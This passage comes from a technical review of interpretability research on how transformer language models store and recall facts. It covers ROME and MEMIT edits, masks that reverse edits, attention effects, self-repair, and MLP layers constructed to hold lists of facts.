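The dispute is mostly about whether a dormant direction is a real part of the model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer may instead contain two signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. They consider this less likely, partly because they expect dormant directions in almost any MLP layer that lies between two components that communicate. On either reading, an edit to the layer can change the answer even though the layer as a whole adds little to that answer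 in a normal run.

### One mask for many edits

If edits override old facts without replacing them, the old answers should be recoverable. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to recover them with a mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the edited matrix. Each zero deletes one weight. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits to CounterFact facts from ten relations, then trained a single mask to work on all the edited matrices. They trained it to make the old answer more likely than the new one, delete few weights and keep the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model.

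The mask was tested on 1,700 other edits from the same relations. An edit counts as undone if the old answer is more likely than the new one. Without the mask, fewer than 2% of edits in every model counted as undone.

| Model | Weights deleted | Unseen edits undone | Top prediction same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |

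The masks also undid 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 for ten relations that were absent from training. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits to different facts rely on the same small set of weights, and that ROME suppresses old facts but leaves them in the model.

The mask also repaired some of the damage that ROME had done. Editing raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In LLaMA-3.2, where the edits did little general damage, the mask raised perplexity slightly, from 9.6 after editing to 10.1.

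### Were the old answers still intact?

In one sense, the old facts must have survived, because ROME changes one matrix and leaves anything stored in other layers intact. The mask might show that this information is enough to produce the old answer once the edit's effect is removed. But the mask was trained to restore old answers, so it may have learned to favour them whether or not the model still contained the facts.

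The mask for GPT-2 XL covers about 10 million weights, which is enough to learn shortcuts. The 1,700 test edits have only 204 different old answers, and many of these probably also appear in the training set, so a mask could do fairly well by favouring answers that are often correct for a relation. But it could not have memorized the right answer for each test subject, because almost every subject appears only once. Such shortcuts also poorly explain the 77% on new relations in GPT-2 XL. The 59% in LLaMA-3.2 is less convincing, since a mask that left the model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50%.

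Many of the old answers also had low probabilities before the edits. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave them an average probability of 0.045, compared with 0.866 for the new answers after ROME edits. For many records, undoing the edit therefore restored only a slight preference for the true answer, which the model would not have stated even before the edit. The corresponding probabilities in LLaMA-3.2 were about 0.00002 and 0.0002. Such low probabilities after successful edits may mean that the researchers scored tokens that the model rarely writes, which would make the results for that model less reliable.

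In GPT-2 XL, the mask also deletes mostly parts of the original matrix rather than what ROME wrote. The edits had changed the deleted weights only about a tenth as much as the average weight in the matrix. The deletions were concentrated in the weights that feed a few of the layer's 1,600 output numbers, and the mask removed almost three quarters of the weights for one of them.

The results for MEMIT support the same conclusion. Holmov and colleagues used it to edit five layers of GPT-2 XL and trained a mask for only the last of them. The mask deleted 4.5% of that layer's weights and undid 74% of unseen edits. MEMIT divides each change about equally among the layers, so removing one layer's share should leave roughly four fifths of the change in place. The mask probably counteracts the edit as well as removing part of it.

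A simpler experiment by Holmov and colleagues provides better evidence that the old answers survive. They set to zero the 30% of weights in each edited matrix that had changed most from the original. In both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2, this undid more than 90% of the edits. The method involves no training and doesn't use the old answers, so it can't have learned to favour them. The rest of the model must still have contained enough information to make the old answer more likely than the new one. The experiment doesn't show whether that information was in other layers, in the remaining 70% of the edited matrix, or in both.

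Holmov and colleagues also tested whether edits need the weights that the mask deletes. They made new ROME edits with the mask in place, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits still succeeded without the mechanism they describe as necessary. The drop could also have other causes. The mask may delete part of what ROME writes, and it was trained to restore old answers, so a new edit has to overcome the mask as well as the stored fact. A random mask that deletes as many weights from the same outputs would be a useful comparison.

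### Excess attention to the edited subject

To find out how edits override old facts, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer directly adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer added 4.55 to the new answer's score, whereas before the edit it had added only 0.13 to the old answer's. Attention layers above it also added much more than usual. In LLaMA-3.2, the biggest increase from attention layers came later, in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed most of these increases, and MLP layers above the edit behaved much as before. Holmov and colleagues infer that edits succeed by drawing excess attention to the edited signal.

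However, these measurements show what the attention layers add, not where their heads attend. A head's output depends on both how strongly it attends to a token and the information at that token. If an edit puts a very strong signal for "Paris" at the subject, the head will add more to the score of "Paris" even if its attention to the subject hasn't increased.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured attention directly after using ROME to edit 1,683 facts in GPT-J. They found that attention to the last token of the edited subject increased too much in some heads in the middle and upper layers. The more attention shifted, the more likely the model was to give the new answer where it didn't belong. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model tends to give "New York" as the tower's colour.

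This side effect is severe. When Wang and colleagues asked about other attributes of the edited subject, the model preferred the true answer to the inserted one in 11.9% of cases, down from 79.7% before the edit. The usual specificity score, measured on prompts about other subjects, fell only from 82.4% to 79.5%. But when they put the edited statement in front of those same prompts, the edited model scored 30.4% and the unedited model 62.0%.

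Wang and colleagues tested whether attention was the cause by copying the unedited model's attention patterns into ten adjacent layers of the edited one. This lowered the probability of the misplaced answer by 54% in one test and 90% in the other. Excess attention is therefore an important cause of the side effects.

The extra attention may not be necessary for the edit itself. Wang and colleagues penalized changes in attention during editing in the heads most affected. Across five models and five editing methods, this greatly reduced the side effects while lowering edit success by at most 0.19%. If edits depended on excess attention in these heads, limiting it should have made them fail much more often. The penalty covers only some heads and doesn't remove all of the excess, so Holmov and colleagues could still be right about the rest. A simpler account of both sets of results is that ROME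 writes a very strong signal at the subject, and heads that already copy information from there pass it on. The extra attention would then mainly cause the answer to appear in the wrong places.

### Edits at random locations

If an edit can work in a layer without the fact, a fair test of localization must include randomly chosen locations. Wang and Veitch did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They edited single heads in one experiment and compared groups of 16 in another. They trained a classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads where it was most accurate.

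Wang and Veitch applied an existing editing method to the selected heads and to 16 random groups of the same number of heads. The method adds a fixed vector to each head's output, based on the difference between the head's average output for true and false answers. Editing the selected heads gave much better results, and editing many of the random groups had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

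They then trained the best edit they could find for each group. This time the random groups often did as well as the selected one, and both came close to the result of training the attention layers throughout the model. The earlier difference had come from the editing method, which used the same head outputs as the classifier. A head where the classifier did badly was therefore also likely to get a poor vector.

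ROME is more like the trained edits, because it searches for the best vector for each fact. A search this flexible could succeed in many places that have no special connection to the fact. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at a suggested location leaves three questions open:

- Do edits work better where the evidence for localization is stronger?
- Is that location necessary for changing the behaviour?
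- Is it the best place to edit?

Answering any of these requires edits at other locations. Wang and Veitch would set the strictest standard for claims that a small set of components can be used to monitor a behaviour, requiring the location to be unique, or at least necessary.

Comparing single-layer and multi-layer edits doesn't show where facts are stored either. *But is it really in Rome*, a forum post on the limitations of ROME, argues that knowledge doesn't seem to be localized in one layer, because MEMIT works better by editing several. But spreading an edit across layers may help because each layer then needs a smaller change, wherever the original facts are.

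### Reversed, reworded and implied facts

Another way to judge an edit is to test whether it carries over to reversed statements and synonyms, as Niu and colleagues did. For example, if an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras's field of work to linguistics, the model should call him a linguist.

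| Model | Edited relation | Edit success | Test | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82% | Synonym | 52.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of a country | 99.79% | Reversal | 25.17% |
| GPT-2 XL | Country that a city is capital of | 96.37% | Reversal | 23.71% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Field of work | 100% | Synonym | 58.36% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital of a country | 100% | Reversal | 33.64% |
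| LLaMA-2 7B | Country that a city is capital of | 100% | Reversal | 33.40% |

Niu and colleagues see these scores as evidence that ROME changes associations between words rather than knowledge. The reversal scores are weak evidence for this, because unedited models have a similar problem. A model that learns in training that A is B often can't answer a question that starts from B, unless the training text also states the fact in that order. An edited fact that works in only one direction may therefore resemble one learned in training. A fairer test would train a model on the new fact in one direction and compare its reversal score with ROME's.

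ROME's method also makes reversal unlikely. After an edit that changes Canada's capital to Rome, the new vector appears when the model reads "Canada". A prompt that begins with "Rome" produces a different key, and the edit also has to compete with the model's strong association between Rome and Italy. In Niu and colleagues' example, the edited GPT-2 XL completed the "Rome" prompt with "Italy" and still described Ottawa as Canada's capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa".

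The low synonym scores are harder to excuse. Both prompts have the same subject, so the new vector should be present in both, and a model that has learned that someone works in linguistics should usually be able to call them a linguist. However, ROME's search may partly explain the scores, because its penalty for changing what follows "Anaxagoras is a" discourages the change that the test measures.

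Edits also often fail to reach facts that follow from the new one. In one example that Niu and colleagues cite, an edit changes the university that the software engineer Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say that he studied in Boston instead of Dublin. In earlier tests, edits succeeded on about 50% of such implied facts, compared with about 90% of paraphrases. So edits do reach some implied facts, as when GPT-2 XL placed the relocated Eiffel Tower near St. Peter's Basilica.

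Holmov and colleagues attribute these failures to suppression, because the original knowledge remains in the model. But completely replacing a stored fact could cause the same failures if the model stores related facts separately. For example, an edit could erase Ottawa from what the model retrieves at "Canada" but leave a separate association from "Ottawa" to Canada.

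## How widely is a fact spread across layers and attention heads?

Researchers who call a fact "distributed" may mean that it involves many neurons within a layer, many layers, or attention heads as well as MLP layers. These kinds of spread are independent, so a fact could involve thousands of neurons in a single MLP layer, or one neuron in each of ten layers.

The strictest version of the key-value account gives each fact its own neuron or handful of neurons, so any wide spread within a layer contradicts it. Meng and colleagues' version treats a fact as a pattern across a whole layer and allows several middle layers to contribute. Only evidence that models store many of their facts outside the MLP layers would contradict that version.

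### Many neurons in a layer

In *Fact Finding*, a series of Google DeepMind posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain neuron by neuron how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model assigned the correct sport a probability above 50%.

The researchers first reduced the model to the parts needed for the task. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the pieces of a name together at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a vector from which the sport can be read, and an attention head in layer 16 copies the sport to the end of the prompt. When the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a simple classifier built from that head's weights, accuracy was still 98%. When they also removed attention from layer 2 onwards and read the sport after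 layer 6, accuracy was 85%. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%.

Causal tracing did not settle whether the MLP layers supply a fact or only identify the subject. If these layers only gave each athlete a distinctive code, and a later component looked up the sport, a classifier trained on the codes of some athletes would do no better than chance on the others. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind found instead that accuracy on athletes left out of the training rose fairly smoothly through these layers, with a clear jump between layers 4 and 5. Names give some hints about sports, but the researchers doubt that hints alone could produce good accuracy. For this type of fact, the MLP layers do seem to supply the answer.

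How the neurons do this is much less clear. One difficulty is that names share tokens. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. If a neuron only adds up a score for each token, the two players' scores have the same sum as the scores for the invented names "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", so a neuron that responds to both players must also respond to at least one of the invented names.

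One solution would be to have neurons that each detect a combination, such as "Michael" with "Jordan", and write out everything the model knows about that person. The researchers found three results that count against this:

- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers reduced performance, so later layers build on what earlier ones have computed.
- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. Across nine facts, only two had even moderately correlated effects, and both had a year as the answer.
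- Many of the neurons that pass the sport on receive names that earlier layers have already combined.

For the third result, they measured how much more active a neuron is for a full name than its parts would predict:

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{another Jordan}) - E(\text{another Michael}) + E(\text{neither})$$

Here *E* is the average activation. The result is 0 for a neuron that adds up token scores and 1 for one whose activation is 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise. Typically, only about 23% of this excess arose in the neuron itself, and the rest was already in its input.

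The second hypothesis was that the first few MLP layers scramble each name into a unique code, which the next few look up. The smooth rise in accuracy rules out a clean division, because a purely scrambled code would reveal nothing about the sport. The idea may still be partly true, since the outputs of most of these layers had lost 60% to 70% of any trace of the simple sum of tokens.

The researchers did find one neuron with a recognizable role, in layer 5. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Fixing it at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, equivalent to a drop in the typical probability of the right word from about 85% to 75%. But the neuron also responds to unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links", and it responds to baseball players in general,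 so it can't be where the model stores any individual player's sport.

These results contradict the strict version of the key-value account, at least for athletes in Pythia, but fit the version in which a fact is a pattern across layers of neurons. They also differ from the results for entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, where a single neuron affects recall of many facts about a person. The test of nine facts covered only one athlete, so the two models may be less different than they look.

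A neuron-by-neuron explanation may still exist, even though the search didn't find one. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons in total, and 1,500 athletes are too few to determine what each neuron does. Nanda and colleagues suspect a deeper reason for the failure, that arbitrary facts have no structure for training to exploit. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport barely helps to predict George Brett's, so training doesn't steer the model towards a method that people could easily interpret.

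### Recall in steps

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), is the best-known general description of how models recall facts across layers. (Geva also led the 2020 study of MLP keys and values.) The 2023 study tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each, all of which that model completed correctly.

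One experiment blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to certain earlier positions, across nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other positions lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the end of the prompt before information about the subject does.

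To see what the model had retrieved about a subject, Geva and colleagues used the model's final matrix to convert the hidden state at the subject's last token into a ranked list of tokens. They measured the share of the top 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. It rose through the layers to nearly half. For Iron Man, the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

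Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero at this position reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. As with causal tracing, this test alone can't distinguish recalling facts from recognizing a name. Words associated with a subject are also a rough proxy for facts. But these findings agree with the more careful result for athletes.

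In the last step, attention heads extract the answer. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever an attention layer's output at the end of the prompt, converted into words, had the model's answer at the top. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention from the last token made it rarer:

| Positions that the last token could not read | Prompts with an extraction by attention |
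|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| The subject | 30.2% |
| Everything except the subject | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject's last token and the last token itself | 44.4% |

In this three-step description, the MLP layers are still the main source of facts, but some of the storage is in lower layers than Meng and colleagues had proposed. This complicates their account but doesn't contradict it.

### A few token positions

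Wang and Xu (2025) argue against the view that facts are distributed in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They ran a version of causal tracing on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using 26 types of fact. In separate runs, they added noise to the subject, the relation or both, then restored one hidden state at a time.

When noise was added to the subject, almost all the states that recovered the answer were at the subject's tokens, and the same was true of the relation and its tokens. When both were noisy, only states at the last token of the prompt recovered the answer well. This held whether the subject or the relation came first. Wang and Xu conclude that the model confines its knowledge to the relevant tokens instead of distributing it.

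Part of this follows from the experiment's design. If noise is added only to the subject's tokens, those are the only states in the lowest layers that need to be restored. The result when noise is added to both the subject and the relation is also unsurprising, since restoring the subject alone leaves the relation damaged.

The token position of a hidden state is separate from the location of the weights that produce it. Each layer applies the same weights at every token, so an activation can be confined to one position even if hundreds of thousands of neurons in many layers contribute to it. Wang and Xu's subject states extend over layers 0 to 14 of 32. Their evidence supports the claim, also made by Meng and colleagues, that recall happens at particular tokens, and it is compatible with all three kinds of spread in the weights.

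### Partial answers that add up

Even at the end of the prompt, the answer doesn't come from a single head. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied this step in Pythia-2.8B with a small set of handwritten prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of".

Because the last hidden state is a sum, they could multiply each component's output by the final matrix to see how much it directly adds to the score of each word. They also split each attention head's contribution by the token that it came from. They found four sources of the answer:

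- Subject heads read the subject and promote facts about it, whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some still promote "basketball".
- Relation heads read the relation and promote many possible answers, such as the names of countries, regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers at the last token also promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

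Parts of a model can together produce the right answer even if none of them would produce it alone. The invented scores below show how this works with two parts and three possible words.

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain | Probability of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 47% |
| Relation heads and MLP layers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47% |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 79% |

Chughtai and colleagues think that models may combine several simple mechanisms because these are easier to learn than one that does everything. Small scores for wrong answers also have little effect on the prediction, since softmax gives the word with the highest total a disproportionately large share of the probability.

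Additive recall is limited evidence that a fact is stored in many places, because it mostly shows that many components help produce the answer. A relation head that promotes every country contains nothing about the Colosseum. Only the subject heads and the mixed heads distinguish the Colosseum from a landmark in Spain, and they read a hidden state to which earlier layers have already added information about the subject. The fact itself could still be stored in the MLPs of those earlier layers.

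The result is a bigger problem for methods that locate facts by their effect on the answer, because such a method could select relation heads or late MLP layers for every question about countries. Something similar happened with the knowledge neurons that many facts share. Chughtai and colleagues' evidence is also limited. They counted a prompt as correct if the answer was in the top ten, and they found signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

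### What happens when a layer is removed

Removing a component should show how much a model depends on it, unless other components make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output from other prompts and measured how much each later layer directly added to the answer's score.

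Removing an important attention layer often made a later one contribute more. In one example, removing attention in layer 18 increased layer 20's contribution. In the middle layers, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost score on average. At that rate, removing a layer that normally adds 3 to the answer's score might lower the score by only about 0.9, so the layer would look much less important than it normally is.

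The 70% combines two mechanisms, and only the first is a backup. In the first, a later attention layer takes over. In the second, late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score stop doing so. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the answer's score and an MLP layer subtracts 2 in response, for a net gain of 2. If the attention layer is removed, the MLP layer no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4, even though no other component has supplied the answer.

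The balance between backup by other attention heads and reduced subtraction by MLP layers changes with depth. Compensation was most predictable when McGrath and colleagues removed attention in layer 23 of 32, where the removal explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' response. But nearly all of that response came from MLP layers subtracting less, so it is poor evidence of a second copy of the fact. Even a true backup at the last token may only be another head that reads the same information from the subject.

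Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models in several families and found that the rest of the model partly compensated, to widely varying degrees. They used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They also traced the MLP layers' part in this compensation to a small set of neurons that erase what earlier components have written.

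Compensation doesn't contradict the key-value account, and it even weakens objections based on the small effect of silencing a supposed store of facts.

### Layers that undo each other

MLP layers also cancel earlier outputs without any intervention on the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what different layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

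In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two outputs are equally long, −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. The outputs of layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model, where models also build up information about a subject. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show it.

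The second layer in a pair responds directly to the first. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled the first layer's contribution, the second opposed it more strongly. The opposition is selective. Among the 50 strongest directions in a layer's output, which account for at least 15% of its variance, the next layer cancelled many almost completely and strengthened others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possibilities and the next one, after gathering more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this explanation.

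This weakens the simple picture in which every layer's output stays in the residual stream. In the five affected model families, reading a fact from one MLP layer's values doesn't show that the fact survives the next layer. But the study did not test facts, so they may be among the content that later layers keep or strengthen. The earlier results for GPT-2 XL are less affected, since GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern.

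### Questions that need two facts

Some questions depend on a fact about something they don't mention. To answer "Who is the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen?", the model has to identify the country as Portugal before it can look up Portugal's head of state. If it identifies Portugal only in the middle layers, it can no longer use facts about Portugal stored in the early MLP layers, because a single forward pass never returns to them. The model would need the same facts in later layers too.

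In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They used gradients to score how important each component was for 100 two-step questions. MLPs dominated in layers 0 to 10 and mattered again in layers 17 to 22. Both attention heads and MLPs were important in layers 29 to 35. Heads that mainly affected the intermediate answer tended to come before those that mainly affected the final one.

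Editing results are also consistent with a fact being stored at several depths. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions about the new facts correctly, but only 12.5% of questions that needed several steps. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned selected attention and MLP components throughout the model, which raised these figures to 73.9% and 49.0%. They attribute the improvement to better routing of information, but their experiments can't separate this from the effect of changing the fact at several depths. Their method also trains many more weights than ROME.

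Hochman and colleagues found that more than one set of layers can recall most facts, which would fit with a fact being stored at several depths. Such storage would complicate the key-value account because there would be no single entry to edit, but each copy could still be an entry in an MLP layer.

### Facts in the attention heads

Evidence that attention heads store facts is a more direct challenge. In principle, they can. Leaving out constant terms, a head's output at one token is

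$$\sum_s \alpha_s\, W_{VO}\, x_s$$

Here *x* is the hidden state at each token *s* the head reads, *α* is the share of the head's attention on that token, and *W*ᵥₒ is the product of two of the head's weight matrices. If all the attention goes to the subject, the head computes *W*ᵥₒ*x*. This has the same form as the linear memory that ROME assumes in an MLP layer, so *W*ᵥₒ can also turn a vector for the Space Needle into one for Seattle.

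Attention heads are limited in how they can store facts. Each head in GPT-2 XL passes its information through only 64 numbers, so its output is more constrained than an MLP layer's. The value and output matrices have about 5 million weights per layer across all heads, compared with about 20 million in the MLP layer. A fixed linear map also has the Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan problem if it reads name tokens separately, though it works much better once early MLP layers have combined the name. These limits are not decisive, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without MLP layers stored about as much per parameter as ordinary ones after enough training.

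Geva and colleagues looked for facts of this kind in trained models. For each subject and answer, they used the weights of each head to list the ten words most strongly associated with each of the subject's tokens. The right answer was on at least one head's list in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads contained hundreds of them.

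The answer was also rarely prominent before extraction. On average, it ranked about 1,000th among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens in the subject's hidden state, but first in the attention output. The heads must therefore do more than pass on the top token. They might add the fact from their own weights, or select it from a hidden state that contains it in a form the final matrix decodes poorly.

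The head in layer 16 that reads athletes' sports is an example of selection, because the sport is already represented by layer 6 and the head's weights work as a general classifier for athletes. A head looks more like a store of associations if it can connect a subject's raw tokens to the right answer before any MLP layer has processed them. Testing a head on raw tokens is only approximate, because heads in the upper layers normally receive processed hidden states. It also can't show that the model relies on the association.

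If the model does rely on these heads, MLP layers are not the only place it stores facts. The MLP layers may still store most facts, since the associations were missing in 60% to 70% of extractions and those layers did far more than attention to fill the subject's hidden state.

### Differences between model families

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, and newer models may use their layers and attention heads differently. Choe and colleagues found that early attention layers played a larger role in factual recall in Qwen-based models than in GPT and LLaMA models, although those layers may only have been combining the tokens of names.

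Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, compared GPT-J with Qwen3-8B. They scored each neuron by how much it raises the log probability of the right answer at the last token, then added up the scores by layer for eight types of fact. In GPT-J, attention layers 7, 26 and 27 were among the nine most important for every type. The most important MLP layers varied more by type of fact. For nationality and continent, the top nine were all in layers 15 to 26, while for authors, six of the nine were in layers 5 to 10.

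Yang and colleagues describe GPT-J as having a fixed separation between layers, and Qwen3-8B as having an arrangement that changes with the subject area. They argue that earlier editing methods fail on multi-step questions partly because they neglect deeper layers. Their own editor beat one such method, PMET, by 9.44% in GPT-J and by 37.46% in Qwen3-8B, which suggests that layer choices developed on older models may work poorly on newer ones.

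There are two reasons to be cautious about the rankings. For languages and sports teams in GPT-J, the published lists for attention and MLP layers contain the same nine layer numbers in the same order. This is unlikely to happen by chance, so the table may contain a mistake. Scoring neurons at the last token also favours components that promote the answer word over those that retrieve facts at the subject.

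Yang and colleagues also set the most important 1% of neurons to zero, which lowered accuracy on the related type of fact by more than 90% in both models. Removing a random 1% lowered it by 8% to 9%. The important neurons clearly matter, but removing a neuron that helps produce the names of languages would also lower accuracy, even if that neuron didn't store which language any country speaks. Comparing the two models shows that they differ in how they produce answers, but doesn't show whether they differ in where they store facts.

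### Splitting the weights into parts

Nearly all of these experiments take the model's own components as their units: a neuron, a head or a layer. If a fact uses pieces of several heads, each piece may look unimportant or confusing by itself. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead let an algorithm find the units in the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

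$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T$$

Each part has rank one, like a ROME edit. It responds to one direction in its input, *v*, and writes in one direction, *u*. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the parts can overlap.

Many such sums are possible, so training favors one in which the model needs as few parts as possible to process any given text. The model should then behave normally on that text when the researchers remove the parts it doesn't need. To make this test demanding, the algorithm searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. A sum therefore fails if the model behaves normally only when all the unneeded parts are present, or only when all of them are absent.

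Bushnaq and colleagues used this method to break a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into parts. Many of the parts had recognizable roles, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. One behaviour they broke down this way was attending to the previous token. A search that examines heads one at a time could miss a part spread over several heads or mistake it for several separate mechanisms.

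Their case studies cover possessive pronouns and closing brackets, so they don't show whether facts in attention layers are also spread over several heads. Researchers could test the method on facts by using ROME to write a fact into a model and checking whether the algorithm recovers it as a single part. ROME is convenient for this test because each edit adds exactly one rank-one part to a known matrix.

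## Can a model be built so that its facts have a known place?

The experiments described so far searched for facts that a model had stored during ordinary training. Researchers can avoid the search by deciding in advance where the facts should go. Some calculate an MLP layer's weights from a list of facts, some add a look-up table to a transformer, and others control which weights each training text can change. They still have to check that the facts stay in the chosen place and that the rest of the model doesn't learn them too.

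### MLP layers calculated from a list of facts

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of keys, such as vectors for countries, and a matching list of values, such as vectors for their capitals. A layer stores these pairs if its output for each key has a larger dot product with the matching value than with any other value.

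They build a gated MLP layer and fill the matrix that produces the first of its two intermediate vectors with random numbers. Each fact then gives linear equations for the matrix that produces the second vector, and they solve all the equations at once with standard algebra. To keep the layer small, they use a random projection to compress each value into a short code. The layer's last matrix expands the code into a vector close enough to pick out the right answer.

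The code's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. If the values are well spread out, the number of parameters is therefore proportional to the number of facts times that logarithm, and no method can make it grow more slowly. A simple layer with one neuron per fact needs parameters in proportion to the number of facts times the length of a hidden state, which is usually far more. For MLP layers trained on the same kind of list, the number of parameters grew at the same rate as for the calculated layers but was about a twentieth as large, so training must find a more compact arrangement.

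*MLPs are Hebbians* gives a recipe with no equations to solve. Both input matrices, *A* and *G*, are random, and the last matrix, *B*, is a sum with one term per fact:

$$\phi(x) = (Ax)\odot(Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^T$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, so *φ*(*x*) is the vector of neuron activations. When the layer receives a key, it returns a mixture of all the values, each weighted roughly by the square of the dot product between its own key and the one received. If all keys have length 1 and two of them have a dot product of 0.3, the wrong value gets about 0.09 times the weight of the right one. The layer has a known list of facts, but every fact adds something to the value of every neuron, so no neuron belongs to any one fact.

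The small wrong contributions add up. For *F* facts, *m* neurons and well-spread keys of length *d*, the right answer leads every other by at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where *C* is a constant. This lead matters inside a transformer because attention also picks up other words, so the key that reaches the MLP layer is slightly wrong. A layer that barely ranks the right answer first fails on such keys. Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off, in which layers that held more facts were harder for the surrounding transformer to use.

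Dugan and colleagues tested whether the facts stayed in the layer by training a one-layer transformer around a frozen MLP layer that already held them. They then swapped in another MLP layer with different facts. The model gave the new answers with more than 99% accuracy, whereas it would have kept giving the old ones if attention had memorized the old facts. In a version with sentences about authors and their books, the swap raised the loss on other words by at most about 3%.

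However, the rest of the model had little chance to learn the facts. In the recall task, the researchers removed the residual connections and fixed two of the attention matrices so that attention passed vectors on unchanged. They also gave the model a layer that already contained every answer, so the model did not need to store the facts again during training. An ordinary model has to learn its facts and how to retrieve them at the same time.

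Swapping also worked better than editing in experiments by Dugan and colleagues, scoring about twice as high as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit when 10% of the facts changed. But swapping requires a complete list of what the layer should contain, which nobody has for an ordinary model.

These constructions prove that an MLP layer can hold facts very efficiently and that attention can use them there, but not that ordinary training produces the same arrangement. *MLPs are Hebbians* proves that almost any gated MLP layer can be rewritten as a memory of this kind, but the result, like the earlier key-value formulas, holds whatever the layer computes.

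### Tables that look up runs of words

Engram, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, adds large tables to a transformer and uses the text itself to choose an entry (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). At each token, Engram takes the runs of two and three tokens that end there. For the last token of "The Space Needle", these are "Need le" and "Space Need le". The shorter run also occurs in "knitting needle", while the longer one is nearly specific to the tower.

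A fixed formula, called a hash function, turns each run into a row number. There are far more possible runs than rows, so different runs sometimes share a row. Engram therefore looks up each run in several tables with different hash functions, which makes it unlikely that two runs share all their rows. It joins the vectors from these rows into one long vector, *e*, and adds a version of it to the hidden state, *h*:

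$$h' = h + \alpha\,W_V e, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h\cdot W_K e}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

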